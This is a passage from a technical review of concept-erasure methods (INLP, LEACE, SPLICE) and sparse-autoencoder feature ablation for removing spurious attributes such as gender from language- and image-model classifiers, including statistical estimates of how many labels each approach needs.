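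Kumar and colleagues started from classifiers trained on data in which the attribute never varies, so the classifiers should not depend on it and a good eraser should not change their accuracy. In a task of deciding whether two sentences contradict each other, with negation words as the unwanted attribute, INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation above zero. On two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early is not a safe remedy. In a synthetic task where attribute and label matched 80% of the time, by the round in which task accuracy started to drop, changing the attribute in the text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before INLP.

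### How well the example matches real data

In their 2024 work on spurious concepts, Holstege and colleagues tested several erasers on data in which label and attribute match 90% of the time, as they do in the example at a correlation of 0.8. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the task is again to detect contradictions. The unwanted attribute in MultiNLI was whether the second sentence ended in two exclamation marks. They refitted the last layer after each treatment and measured worst-group accuracy on data without the correlation:

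| Treatment | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Joint subspace estimation | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |
| Group-balanced weights | 87.6% | 77.9% | 68.8% |

Waterbirds behaves much like the example. After LEACE, accuracy is 61.1% and 78.6% in the two groups where bird and background match, and 91.1% and 95.4% in the other two. The worst groups also swap on the other two datasets, but there LEACE still does better than the unmodified classifier.

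The example can reproduce this reversal if profession is harder to recognise. Raising the noise in *p* to 1 makes the untouched classifier rely more on gender, and its worst-group accuracy falls to 39.7%. LEACE still keeps $p-0.8g$, because noise doesn't affect the covariance with *z*, and gives a worst-group accuracy of 57.4%. Erasing with biased data can therefore help a classifier that relies heavily on the attribute, although ablating *g* would give 84.1%. That hair colour and contradiction are hard to recognise in this sense is a guess.

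The example makes other simplifications too. Real activations spread each signal over many dimensions, and a classifier can find traces of gender in several of them. One of gender and profession may also be easier to read from the activations than the other. The Pythia classifier did far worse than 50% on female professors and male nurses, so it must have given gender the larger weight. Dictionary features are also never negative, so zeroing one can shift the classifier's score for everyone, whereas in the example zero lies halfway between men and women. The result for perfect correlation does not depend on these simplifications, since $\Sigma_{xz}=\Sigma_{xy}$ in any number of dimensions.

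Holstege and colleagues show that an eraser can work despite strong correlation between *y* and *z* if it also uses the task labels. Their method, joint subspace estimation, fits a probe for *y* and a probe for *z* together and requires their directions to be at right angles. It then removes a direction only if it predicts *z* better than *y*, averaged equally over the four groups. The method relies on examples where *y* and *z* don't match. When the share of matching examples in Waterbirds rose from 90% to 95%, worst-group accuracy fell from 87.8% to 83.3%, which the researchers attribute to the small number of mismatched examples. With no mismatched examples, two of the four groups are empty and no direction can predict *z* better than *y*.

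### SPLICE and the covariance with the label

Joint subspace estimation gives up the guarantee of linear guardedness. SPLICE, also known as SPLINCE, keeps it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for a matrix **P** that satisfies two constraints:

$$\mathbf{P}\,\Sigma_{xz}=\mathbf{0},\qquad \mathbf{P}\,\Sigma_{xy}=\Sigma_{xy}$$

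LEACE also satisfies the left-hand constraint. The right-hand constraint keeps the covariance between activations and task labels unchanged. Of the matrices that satisfy both, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least.

The researchers tested SPLICE on *Bias in Bios* with professors against all other professions. They drew 75,000 training biographies, half of them of professors, and varied the correlation between gender and profession by making male professors and women in other professions together account for 50% to 90% of the sample. After training BERT on the task, they edited its last-layer activations and refitted the classifier with a penalty on large weights. As the correlation grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE and mean projection in both average and worst-group accuracy on uncorrelated test data. At 90%, LEACE preserved only 7% of the squared length of the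 activations' covariance with profession, and mean projection preserved 0.1%. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE preserves 5%.

The example also shows what SPLICE does differently. At a correlation of 0.8, the edited activations are

$$\text{LEACE: } (p-0.8g)\,(0.79,\,-0.26)\qquad\qquad \text{SPLICE: } (p-0.8g)\,(2.78,\,2.22)$$

Both edited representations contain the same single number, $p-0.8g$. SPLICE only makes it larger and places it along the direction of the original covariance. A classifier refitted after either edit scores 62.3% in its worst group.

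Holstege and colleagues prove that this holds for any two projections that delete the same directions, as LEACE and mean projection do, since an invertible linear map connects their outputs. With a penalty on the weights, the projections can give different results, because a signal with a larger scale needs a smaller weight. The penalty makes no difference in the example, where no other direction competes for weight. In their experiments, the gap between SPLICE and LEACE on the biographies became indistinguishable from zero as they weakened the penalty. With all 28 professions, where the link to gender is weaker, refitted classifiers scored between 81.5% and 81.6% after all three erasers, even with a penalty. SPLICE's gain on the biographies thus comes from the penalty's effect on the edited activations, not from extra information in them.

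The case for SPLICE is stronger when the later layers are not refitted. In one test, researchers edited the last layer of Llama 2 7B and measured how much a profession's factual gender, as in "waitress", affects the choice between "he" and "she". Each one-unit increase on a scale of factual maleness multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7 in the original model, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. SPLICE overshot the original value, perhaps because it amplifies what remains, as in the example. All the erasers removed most of the influence of stereotypes.

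At perfect correlation the two constraints contradict each other, because $\Sigma_{xz}$ and $\Sigma_{xy}$ are the same vector and **P** would have to both send it to zero and leave it unchanged. The proof for SPLICE assumes this case does not occur. As the correlation $\rho$ approaches 1, SPLICE has to amplify an ever smaller remainder. In the example, it multiplies $p-\rho g$ by $1/(1-\rho^2)$ in the first coordinate, which is 2.8 at $\rho = 0.8$ and about 50 at $\rho = 0.99$. The noise grows by the same factor.

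### What feature ablation assumes in exchange

Ablation works in the example because the dictionary already contains *p* and *g* as separate features. An SAE trained only on the ambiguous set would probably not learn them separately, since one feature along (1, 1) would reconstruct both signals with a lower sparsity penalty. The SAE has to be trained on text in which gender and profession vary separately, as they presumably do in the general text that Marks and colleagues used.

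Nurses are more often women than men in general text too, and an SAE can mix correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few dictionary features merges signals that tend to occur together, because representing two signals imperfectly lowers the reconstruction error more than representing one perfectly. In one toy model, a feature that should have represented one signal also contained a second at about a quarter of the strength. Toy SAEs with a dictionary feature for each signal learned correlated signals correctly.

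Language models probably have more signals than any dictionary has features. To estimate the mixing, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained SAEs, continued training and measured how far the old directions shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. The shift was much smaller in wide dictionaries, but it appeared in every SAE they tested, the largest of which had 65,536 features. Widening the dictionary also causes a problem called absorption, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one fires instead. A feature for women might then not fire on certain names, and ablating it would have no effect on those names.

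The number of features an SAE can activate at once also affects whether it separates correlated features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports results from a toy model with 50 true features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE allowed 11 active features recovered all 50, while one allowed only five mixed the correlated ones.

The repair would still work with moderate mixing. If the gender feature in the example contained profession at a quarter of its strength, ablating it would leave $p-0.25g$ and a worst-group accuracy of 92.7%. The repair is harder with real activations, because a probe refitted on the ambiguous set can pick up gender from any other direction that still carries it.

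A feature can also point in the right direction and still be useless for ablation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matches each of 22 true signals in a deliberately degraded toy SAE to the most similar dictionary feature. Ablating the matched feature had no effect in 17 cases, because the feature never fired when its signal appeared alone. One of these 17 features had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true direction, enough to count as a successful recovery by the usual standard. Someone who judged that feature only by its direction would wrongly conclude that ablating it had removed the signal.

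Ablation also depends on someone recognising *g* as the unwanted attribute. Accuracy on the ambiguous set can't reveal a mistake, because in the example classifiers using only *p* or only *g* both score 97.7% there.

### Attribute labels from other data

Supervised methods can use outside information too. An eraser needs examples in which gender varies independently of profession, but they can come from professions other than nursing and teaching at a university. Biographies of male and female surgeons would work, because they all share a profession and the difference between the group averages reflects gender. In the example, LEACE fitted to such data removes *g*, and a classifier then trained on the ambiguous set reaches 97.7% in every group. Unlike balanced retraining, this doesn't require any biographies of male nurses.

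The independence doesn't have to be exact. With a leftover correlation of 0.2 in the eraser's data, worst-group accuracy is still 94.2% (first table), slightly better than ablation with the mixed feature above. But gender must have the same direction in both sources, or a classifier refitted on the ambiguous set will use whatever gender information remains.

This route may even be available for the pneumonia classifier that recognises the hospital, one of Marks's examples of data that are hard to disentangle. Both hospitals presumably also X-ray patients for broken ribs. Those images show no difference in pneumonia, and the hospitals' records already identify where each was taken. SHIFT keeps its advantage only where no such data exist or where labelling them would take more work than using SHIFT.

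## Using attribute labels to choose dictionary features

When gender labels are available, a gender probe can replace the person who chooses features in SHIFT. This removes the slowest step of feature ablation, but the method then needs the same kind of labels as erasure and balanced retraining.

### Ranking features with a gender probe

Karvonen and colleagues rank features by an attribution score. For feature *i* and a gender probe with weights $\mathbf{w}_z$, it is

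$$I_i = (\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_z)\,\left(\bar f_i^{\text{ women}}-\bar f_i^{\text{ men}}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the feature's direction, and the bars denote average activations over biographies of women and of men. The dot product is how much the probe's output changes when the feature's activation increases by one unit, and the difference is how much stronger the feature is on average for women. The feature scores sum to the gap between the probe's average output for women and for men, apart from any gender signal in the SAE's error term.

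Suppose a feature for "she" averages 2.0 on women's biographies and 0.1 on men's, and its dot product with the probe is 0.5. Its attribution score is (2.0 − 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.95. A feature that averages 3.0 on both groups scores zero, even if its dot product with the probe is the same. If the SAE and the probe use the same layer, computing these scores takes seconds and needs only stored activations.

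Karvonen and colleagues then zero the features with the largest absolute scores and test the biased classifier on the balanced set, without refitting it. They express the result as a spurious correlation removal (SCR) score:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the classifier's accuracies before and after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained without the spurious correlation. A score of 0 means ablation didn't help, and a score of 1 means the ablated classifier is as accurate as the oracle probe. SHIFT without refitting would score 0.86 on Pythia-70M. Because the score uses average accuracy, it can be high even if the classifier still does badly on one group.

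### Scores on biographies and product reviews

Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on pairs of professions from *Bias in Bios*. For Gemma-2-2B, they also used Amazon reviews labelled by product category and sentiment.

When a language model is the judge, it receives the five text passages that most activate a feature and the five tokens that the feature most promotes, then rates from 0 to 4 how closely the feature relates to each concept on a list. To check the ratings, the researchers labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the prompt where the model's ratings differed from theirs. The final agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures may be too high if they come from the same 60 examples used to adjust the prompt. The model often missed real connections, so the researchers counted any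 rating above 0 as a connection. The list of concepts in their prompt includes gender, so the model doesn't have to identify gender as a relevant concept without help.

Across SAEs, scores with and without this judge had a correlation of 0.81, which supports using the faster version to compare SAEs. The correlation doesn't show that both versions repair a classifier equally well, because one set of scores could still be consistently lower than the other.

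The experiments also showed that feature ablation can work with fewer SAEs. On Pythia-70M, the biased classifier's profession accuracy was 59%. Ablating features in sixteen standard SAEs, which cover the embeddings and the first five layers, raised it to 88%. Using a single SAE at the layer the probe reads raised it to 90%. This was a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero. Much of the original repair came from ablating embedding features. The single SAE has no embedding features to ablate, but its features could still detect single words.

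*SAEBench* applies the SCR score to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, using four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. Its main results come from ablating 20 features, few enough for a person to inspect by hand. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features together, score best. For most other designs, the score falls as the dictionary grows from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, probably because a larger dictionary splits one broad gender feature into many narrow ones, so ablating 20 of them removes less. But the decline mostly persists when more features are ablated, so splitting may not be the whole explanation. A larger dictionary reduces the mixing of correlated signals described in the previous section, but it can make an attribute harder to ablate.

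The scores vary widely even on similar tasks. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a score of 0.04 for professors and nurses after ablating 20 gender features in a standard SAE for Pythia-70M. Given the accuracies in the SHIFT experiment, that would be an improvement of about one percentage point. On the larger Pythia-160M, a single TopK SAE scored 0.63. Combining eight SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights lowered the Pythia-70M score to 0.02, probably because each SAE had its own copies of the gender features and 20 ablations missed most of them. Training each new SAE on what the earlier ones had failed to reconstruct raised the score to 0.07. Some scores on Gemma-2-2B were negative, meaning ablation made the classifier worse.

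### Why a high score doesn't support the label-free claim

A high SCR score shows that an SAE represents gender in a few features that someone with gender labels can find. SHIFT is meant to let a person find such features without those labels. Both require the dictionary to have separate gender features, but a high SCR score does not show that a person could find them without labels.

The gender probe also can't be trained on the ambiguous set alone, because it would then be the same as the biased classifier and its top features would include those for nursing. It needs data in which gender and profession don't always match, and SHIFT was designed for cases where no such data exist.

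If those data also have profession labels, the simplest alternative is to train the profession classifier on them directly. That classifier is the oracle in the formula, so an SAE with a score of 0.8 performs worse than balanced retraining, and the score measures the gap. Ablation with labels could still be useful if the gender labels come from other professions, since balanced retraining isn't possible in that case, but an eraser could use those labels too.

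Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor *SAEBench* used this score to evaluate INLP, LEACE or any other supervised eraser. Karvonen and colleagues say they aim to measure the quality of SAEs, not to improve on existing erasure methods. The baseline in *SAEBench* is principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without using labels. Gadgil and colleagues compare SAEs only with each other. The published scores therefore can't show whether ablating features chosen with labels works better or worse than erasure with the same labels.

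Choosing features by labels can also give high scores to dictionaries that nobody could interpret. In a related test, Karvonen and colleagues ablated the features most important to one class and checked whether probes for other classes were unaffected. Without the language-model judge, an untrained SAE on Gemma-2-2B did relatively well. It had about 9,000 active features per token, compared with 2,304 dimensions in the activation. Among that many random directions, some will align with any probe by chance.

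### Removing profession instead of gender

On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues often reversed the test, ablating profession features to make the classifier better at predicting gender. They did this because their Gemma classifiers relied mostly on profession, which left little room to improve profession accuracy.

A classifier trained on the ambiguous set answers "professor or man" or "nurse or woman". For a female professor, either answer is right about exactly one of the two labels. Its accuracies for gender and profession on the balanced set can therefore average at most 75%, and a gain in one usually means a loss in the other. The table shows the best result from any SAE:

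| Model and professions | Gender accuracy, before → after | Profession accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | 77% → 52% | 72% → 91% |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | 86% → 53% | 63% → 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | 64% → 83% | 86% → 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | 69% → 94% | 80% → 55% |

The reversed version is as good as the original for testing whether an SAE separates two concepts, but using it to repair a classifier does harm. The Gemma figures for professors and nurses imply that the classifier correctly identified the profession of 72% of female professors and male nurses before ablation, and 32% afterwards.

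The Gemma classifier that Marks and colleagues trained for the same two professions had the opposite bias, relying mostly on gender. Training settings may explain much of the difference. Karvonen and colleagues found that with a large batch size (the number of examples per training step), their Gemma probe was less than 55% accurate for gender. They reduced the batch size so that the probe would learn a more even mix of profession and gender signals and the SAEs would have something to remove.

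If the large-batch probe still classified male professors and female nurses almost perfectly, its profession accuracy must have been about 95%, as high as SHIFT with refitting on Gemma. It would have reached this using the ambiguous set, without an SAE, feature reading or gender labels. However, someone without balanced data could not have known which batch size to choose, and nothing suggests that large batches would help on Pythia, where the probe mostly relied on gender.

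### Ablating features in an image model

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used attribute labels without training a probe. They zeroed every feature whose average activation was higher on images with the unwanted attribute than on images without it, by at least a threshold $\tau$. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible classes, so there was no classifier to retrain. The researchers tested the method on Waterbirds and on a version of CelebA that reverses the usual roles, with gender as the intended label and blond hair as the unwanted attribute.

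They chose $\tau$ by trying values between 0.000001 and 1 on validation data, which also required group labels. Under a strict rule, they looked for the best combination of overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed rule, they put the worst group first and let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the best layer and SAE:

| Treatment | CelebA | Waterbirds |
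|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| Neurons ablated, strict rule | 78.9% | 22.4% |
| Features ablated, strict rule | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Neurons ablated, relaxed rule | 80.6% | 22.4% |
| Features ablated, relaxed rule | 86.7% | 36.6% |

Features do better than neurons, but the gains under the strict rule are small. The CelebA accuracies change in steps of 1/180, which suggests that the worst group has 180 images and that the strict rule's gain is six more images classified correctly. Joseph and colleagues also report the best result from up to 12 layers and five kinds of SAE, so some of that gain could be due to chance. The gains under the relaxed rule are harder to dismiss, and they show how much the results depend on the rule for setting $\tau$.

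This method used more attribute labels than last-layer refitting, which needs them only for the validation images and reached 92.9% on Waterbirds. The gap of more than 50 points doesn't reflect only the difference between the methods, because the networks also differ and Kirichenko and colleagues had trained theirs on the task. But someone with enough labels to choose $\tau$ could also fit a new last layer on CLIP's image representations, and Joseph and colleagues don't test this.

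### Zeroing features or weakening them

Zeroing features may be a poor way to use a dictionary when labels are available. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) tried to remove one concept at a time, such as one of four news topics, from two language models. They measured how much more the models' accuracy and confidence fell for the target concept than for the others.

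AURA and attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP) use labelled examples to weaken activations instead of zeroing them. AURA scales down each feature or neuron according to how well it distinguishes the target concept from the rest. APP adjusts each activation separately, by estimating the probability $\pi$ that an activation of that size came from the target concept and multiplying the activation by $1-\pi$. An activation typical only of the target is reduced almost to zero, while one equally likely to come from the target or any of three other concepts is reduced by a quarter.

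On Gemma-2-2B, removal was more selective with SAE features than with neurons in all 40 comparisons using AURA and in 38 of 40 using APP. With zeroing, SAE features were more selective in only 19 of 40, no better than chance. On parts of speech, zeroing SAE features was not selective, because it reduced accuracy equally for the target and the other concepts.

Fereidouni and colleagues' choice of features probably contributed to this. They zeroed those most active on the target concept, which can include features that are active on almost any text. The attribution score excludes such features by comparing average activations between groups. Fereidouni and colleagues' results are good evidence that SAE features separate concepts better than neurons do. But they didn't test a linear eraser, so their results don't show that features are better than a direction fitted with the same labels.

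### Projecting out a direction built from the dictionary

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) compared projection with masking, their term for zero-ablation. They removed gender from CLIP's representations of CelebA images, using half of the images as a reference set with gender labels. For masking, they zeroed 16 chosen features.

Their alternative, Select-and-Project, uses the encoder, the part of the SAE that computes how active each feature is. Each feature *i* has an encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$, and its activation depends on $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$. The method has three steps:

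1. Choose the 16 features whose values differ most between images of men and women. A technique called Stylist does this by comparing the whole distributions, not only the averages.
2. Train a logistic regression to predict gender from those 16 values, which gives each feature a weight $w_i$.
3. Combine the encoder directions into one, and project it out:

$$\mathbf{u}=\sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i\,\mathbf{e}_i$$

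They measured bias by searching for images with text queries and computing the KL divergence between the shares of men and women in the top 500 results and their shares in the whole dataset. The divergence is zero when the shares match. To measure how much the edits harmed performance, they tested how well the edited representations still ranked images by hair colour in the worst group. An AUC of 0.5 on this test is no better than random ranking.

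| How the features were chosen | What was removed | KL divergence | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | Nothing | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Gender probe | Features, by masking | 0.260 | 0.521 |
| Stylist | Features, by masking | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Text prompts | Features, by masking | 0.101 | 0.748 |
| Stylist | The chosen encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Stylist | One combined encoder direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |
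| No features | Direction of an ordinary gender probe | 0.146 | 0.754 |

Ordinary masking with features chosen by a probe made the search results more biased on average and destroyed most of the information about hair colour in the worst group. Select-and-Project reduced the bias with almost no loss of performance. The reduction is smaller than it may appear from the divergences. In a dataset with equally many men and women, a fall in divergence from 0.114 to 0.079 would mean that the share of results showing one gender fell from about 73% to about 70%.

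The choice of features explains much of masking's poor result. With the features chosen by Stylist, masking reduced the divergence to 0.061, lower than with Select-and-Project. The result for probe-chosen features varied between splits of the data, with an interval of ±0.154, so it isn't certain that masking them is worse than doing nothing. On FairFace, a second set of photographs, masking probe-chosen features reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.057, and Select-and-Project reduced it to 0.048. FairFace has no task labels, so it can't show how much the methods harm task performance.

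The loss of hair-colour information is more consistent, since it happened with both label-based methods of choosing features to mask. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that the dictionary represents "male" and "female" only in mixed features, such as "human and male" and "human and female". Removing both features also removes what they share, including information about hair. Giving one a positive weight and the other a negative weight cancels the shared part and leaves the difference between men and women.

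The text-prompt row shows the only dictionary method that didn't use gender labels. The researchers chose features whose values rose and fell with an image's similarity to phrases such as "a photo of a male". Masking these features reduced bias slightly, with little loss of performance. Someone still has to know that gender is the problem, but the method needs only a few phrases instead of labelled images.

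Select-and-Project is close to an ordinary supervised eraser. Its logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the products $\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$, which equals $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ apart from a constant. So $\mathbf{u}$ is the weight vector of a linear gender probe, and projecting it out is one round of INLP, except that the probe has to be a combination of 16 encoder directions. With labels available, the most successful use of the dictionary in this comparison, after accounting for drawbacks, was to help fit a supervised projection.

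The dictionary seems to improve that projection. Projecting out an ordinary gender probe gave a divergence of 0.146, worse than no treatment. Hair colour is correlated with gender in CelebA, and an unrestricted probe can use any such correlation, while a probe built from 16 gender features is less able to do so.

But a single round of INLP is a weak baseline. Mean projection and LEACE would be stronger because they also remove only one direction but achieve linear guardedness. Bărbălau and colleagues tested neither. They argue that their method should work with fewer labelled examples because it fits only 16 weights. This would be an advantage of the dictionary, but they always used half of the images as labelled data.

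## How many attribute labels remove the advantage

No published experiment appears to compare sparse-feature ablation, an eraser such as LEACE or INLP, and balanced retraining on one task with the same small number of labels. The closest experiments compare erasure with retraining but leave out sparse autoencoders (SAEs), or use dictionary features as inputs to probes instead of ablating them. Some simple statistics partly make up for the missing comparison.

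### Erasure and retraining on the same few labels

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares several remedies on nine image datasets. Eight had only 1,000 images for training and validation. The groups that break the correlation had 8 training images and 2 validation images each. In one task, the network had to detect cancer in tissue samples whose colouring revealed which hospital they came from.

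Each remedy started from the same biased network. P-ClArC, the erasure method, estimates a direction for the unwanted attribute, gives every activation the same value along it, and then fine-tunes the network. RR-ClArC instead penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction. The table shows averages over the nine datasets.

| Treatment | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
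| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer refitting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Projection (P-ClArC) | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Sensitivity penalty (RR-ClArC) | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Generated counterexamples (CFKD) | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Erasure beat last-layer refitting here, probably because it used more of the labels. With eight images per group, the balanced subset for refitting has only 32 images, while erasure could estimate its direction from all 800 training images. On the ninth dataset, where the smallest group had 93 training images, refitting had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 70.8%.

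Delzer and Bender acknowledge that they probably weakened last-layer refitting by reusing images the network had already trained on. They also used no weight penalty. When a group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so every method that chose its settings by that accuracy had very little information to go on.

### What a given number of labels can estimate

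Suppose someone labels the gender of $n$ people, half of them women, in text where gender and profession are independent. An eraser needs $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the difference between the average activations of women and men. Assume that activations have $d$ coordinates, which vary independently within each gender with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each group's average then has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$ per coordinate, so the estimated difference has an expected squared error of

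$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat{\boldsymbol{\delta}}-\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2=\frac{4\sigma^2 d}{n}$$

The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect estimate, is approximately

$$\cos^2\approx\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2+4\sigma^2d/n}$$

Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 coordinates. With $\sigma=1$ and a true difference of length 10, the squared cosine is about 0.52 for 100 labels and 0.92 for 1,000.

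The table below shows what this means for the two supervised remedies. It assumes that nurses and professors differ as much as men and women do, along a direction perpendicular to $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. Erasure projects out the estimated gender direction and refits the classifier on a very large ambiguous set. Retraining fits a classifier to $n$ balanced examples, using the difference between the two professions' averages as its weights. A difference of length 4 corresponds to the earlier two-dimensional example, in which the best possible accuracy was 97.7%.

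| Length of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ | Labels | Squared cosine | Gender probe after erasure | Worst group, erasure | Worst group, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.52 | over 99% | 98% | over 99% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 68% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 4 | 100 | 0.15 | 97% | 59% | 78% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 89% | 86% | 94% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.95 | 68% | 97% | 97% |

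Without any treatment, worst-group accuracy would be 50%. If the signals are strong, 100 labels are enough to repair the classifier almost completely, and SHIFT has little remaining advantage. If the signals are weak, the same repair takes thousands of labels. Retraining makes better use of each label than erasure does, but it can't use labels from other professions.

Hiding gender takes far more labels than stopping the classifier from using it. Reducing the remaining difference to one standard deviation takes about $4d$ labels, or 9,200 for this model, however strongly the activations represent gender. LEACE achieves linear guardedness on the data used to fit it, but as He and colleagues point out, it does not guarantee it on new data.

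These figures are probably too pessimistic, because real activations don't vary equally in all directions. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ lies within the 100 directions of greatest variance, which take only unlabelled text to find, then $d$ is effectively 100. With the other assumptions unchanged, 100 labels then give a squared cosine of 0.96 for a difference of length 10 and 0.80 for one of length 4. Shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards zero, can also help, but it has to shrink the noisiest parts of the vector most, because shrinking every part by the same factor doesn't change the vector's direction.

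### Choosing a feature instead of estimating a direction

A dictionary replaces this estimation problem with choosing one of $N$ features, the one whose average activation differs most between women and men. Even if none of the features were related to gender, the largest gap would be about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard errors by chance, or 4.4 for a dictionary of 16,000 features, so a real gender feature needs a larger gap than that to be picked.

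The standard error of the gap is $2s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the feature's standard deviation. A feature whose averages differ by one standard deviation needs about 78 labels to reach 4.4 standard errors, and a difference of two standard deviations needs about 20. Dictionary size matters little, since a dictionary of a million features would raise the requirement only from 78 labels to about 111. These figures are minimums, because a real gap of exactly this size would measure below the threshold about half the time.

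So a good dictionary can make better use of scarce labels than direct estimation, especially when $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is short, but only if it contains a suitable feature. In a synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features while explaining 71% of the variance. The calculation also assumes roughly normal noise, which is unrealistic for sparse features. For example, a feature active in 2% of women's biographies would be active in about one of 50 labelled women's biographies.

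Ablating one feature is rarely enough. Marks and colleagues ablated 55, and weaker features take more labels to distinguish from chance. Someone choosing many features may accept a few mistakes if they are a small share of the features chosen. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes controlling that share with a statistical technique called Model-X knockoffs.

### A test on 113 datasets

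In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionary features help when labels are scarce. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, for tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence implies another. For each dataset, they trained probes on Gemma-2-9B activations using 2 to 1,024 labelled examples.

The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines applied five kinds of classifier, including penalised logistic regression and regression on principal components, directly to the activations.

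The researchers call their comparison a "quiver of arrows". From several methods, they chose the one that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and recorded its test score. They then added SAE probes to the choices and repeated the procedure. The difference between the two scores measures how much SAE probes add to existing methods, without crediting SAEs for lucky wins on the test set.

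SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any number of training examples, and they didn't help when one class was rare or some labels were wrong. With plentiful data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers' commentary, objected that using only one layer somewhat favoured the baselines. The person who replied called this a fair point but expected it to make little difference.

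One explanation is that many of these concepts have no single good feature. For example, a feature for "living room" detected the English phrase almost perfectly but did not fire on its French translation. Another explanation is that the better baselines already reduce the effective dimension, so the dictionary adds little. Both are consistent with the statistical argument that the dictionary should help only where a strong feature exists and the direct estimate is poor.

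Probing is an indirect test of ablation. An SAE probe loses whatever information is in the reconstruction error, while ablation does not. But a probe can succeed with one good gender feature, whereas ablation has to remove every gender feature that a refitted classifier could use.

Probing and label-based ablation both use the labels to choose features by comparing two groups. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that a dictionary generally makes a small set of labels more useful. They are weaker evidence about SHIFT, in which a person chooses the features without such labels.

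### Finding spurious features without a dictionary

One experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues resembles SHIFT more closely. They had one language model describe the eight most useful features for a task and another rank them by relevance. On two of three tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature improved performance on altered data, by 0.024 and 0.052 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the performance drop on altered data remained, so spurious features were not its main cause.

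Features also helped the researchers notice problems in the datasets. On a task of distinguishing ChatGPT's text from human text, a feature that fires on full stops scored 0.82. The researchers checked the data and found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space.

An ordinary probe led to the same discovery. Running the logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text showed that it responded most strongly to punctuation. This method needs no dictionary and, for the biographies, would need no gender labels. Someone could run the biased profession classifier over general text and check whether "she" gets a high score for nursing.

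*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* points out that this baseline may reveal only the strongest signal in a probe and miss a spurious feature that ranks second or third. SAE features separate these signals, and existing tools for browsing them made the search considerably easier. For an attribute nobody has thought of, this may be a larger advantage than needing fewer labels.

### Two cases in favour of dictionary features

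Tilde Research's *Sieve*, a December 2024 case study by Karvonen and three co-authors, reports a task on which SAEs performed best. A software company wanted a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program unusual inputs, without using regular expressions (patterns for matching text). Neither better prompts nor asking a second model to rewrite the answers had worked.

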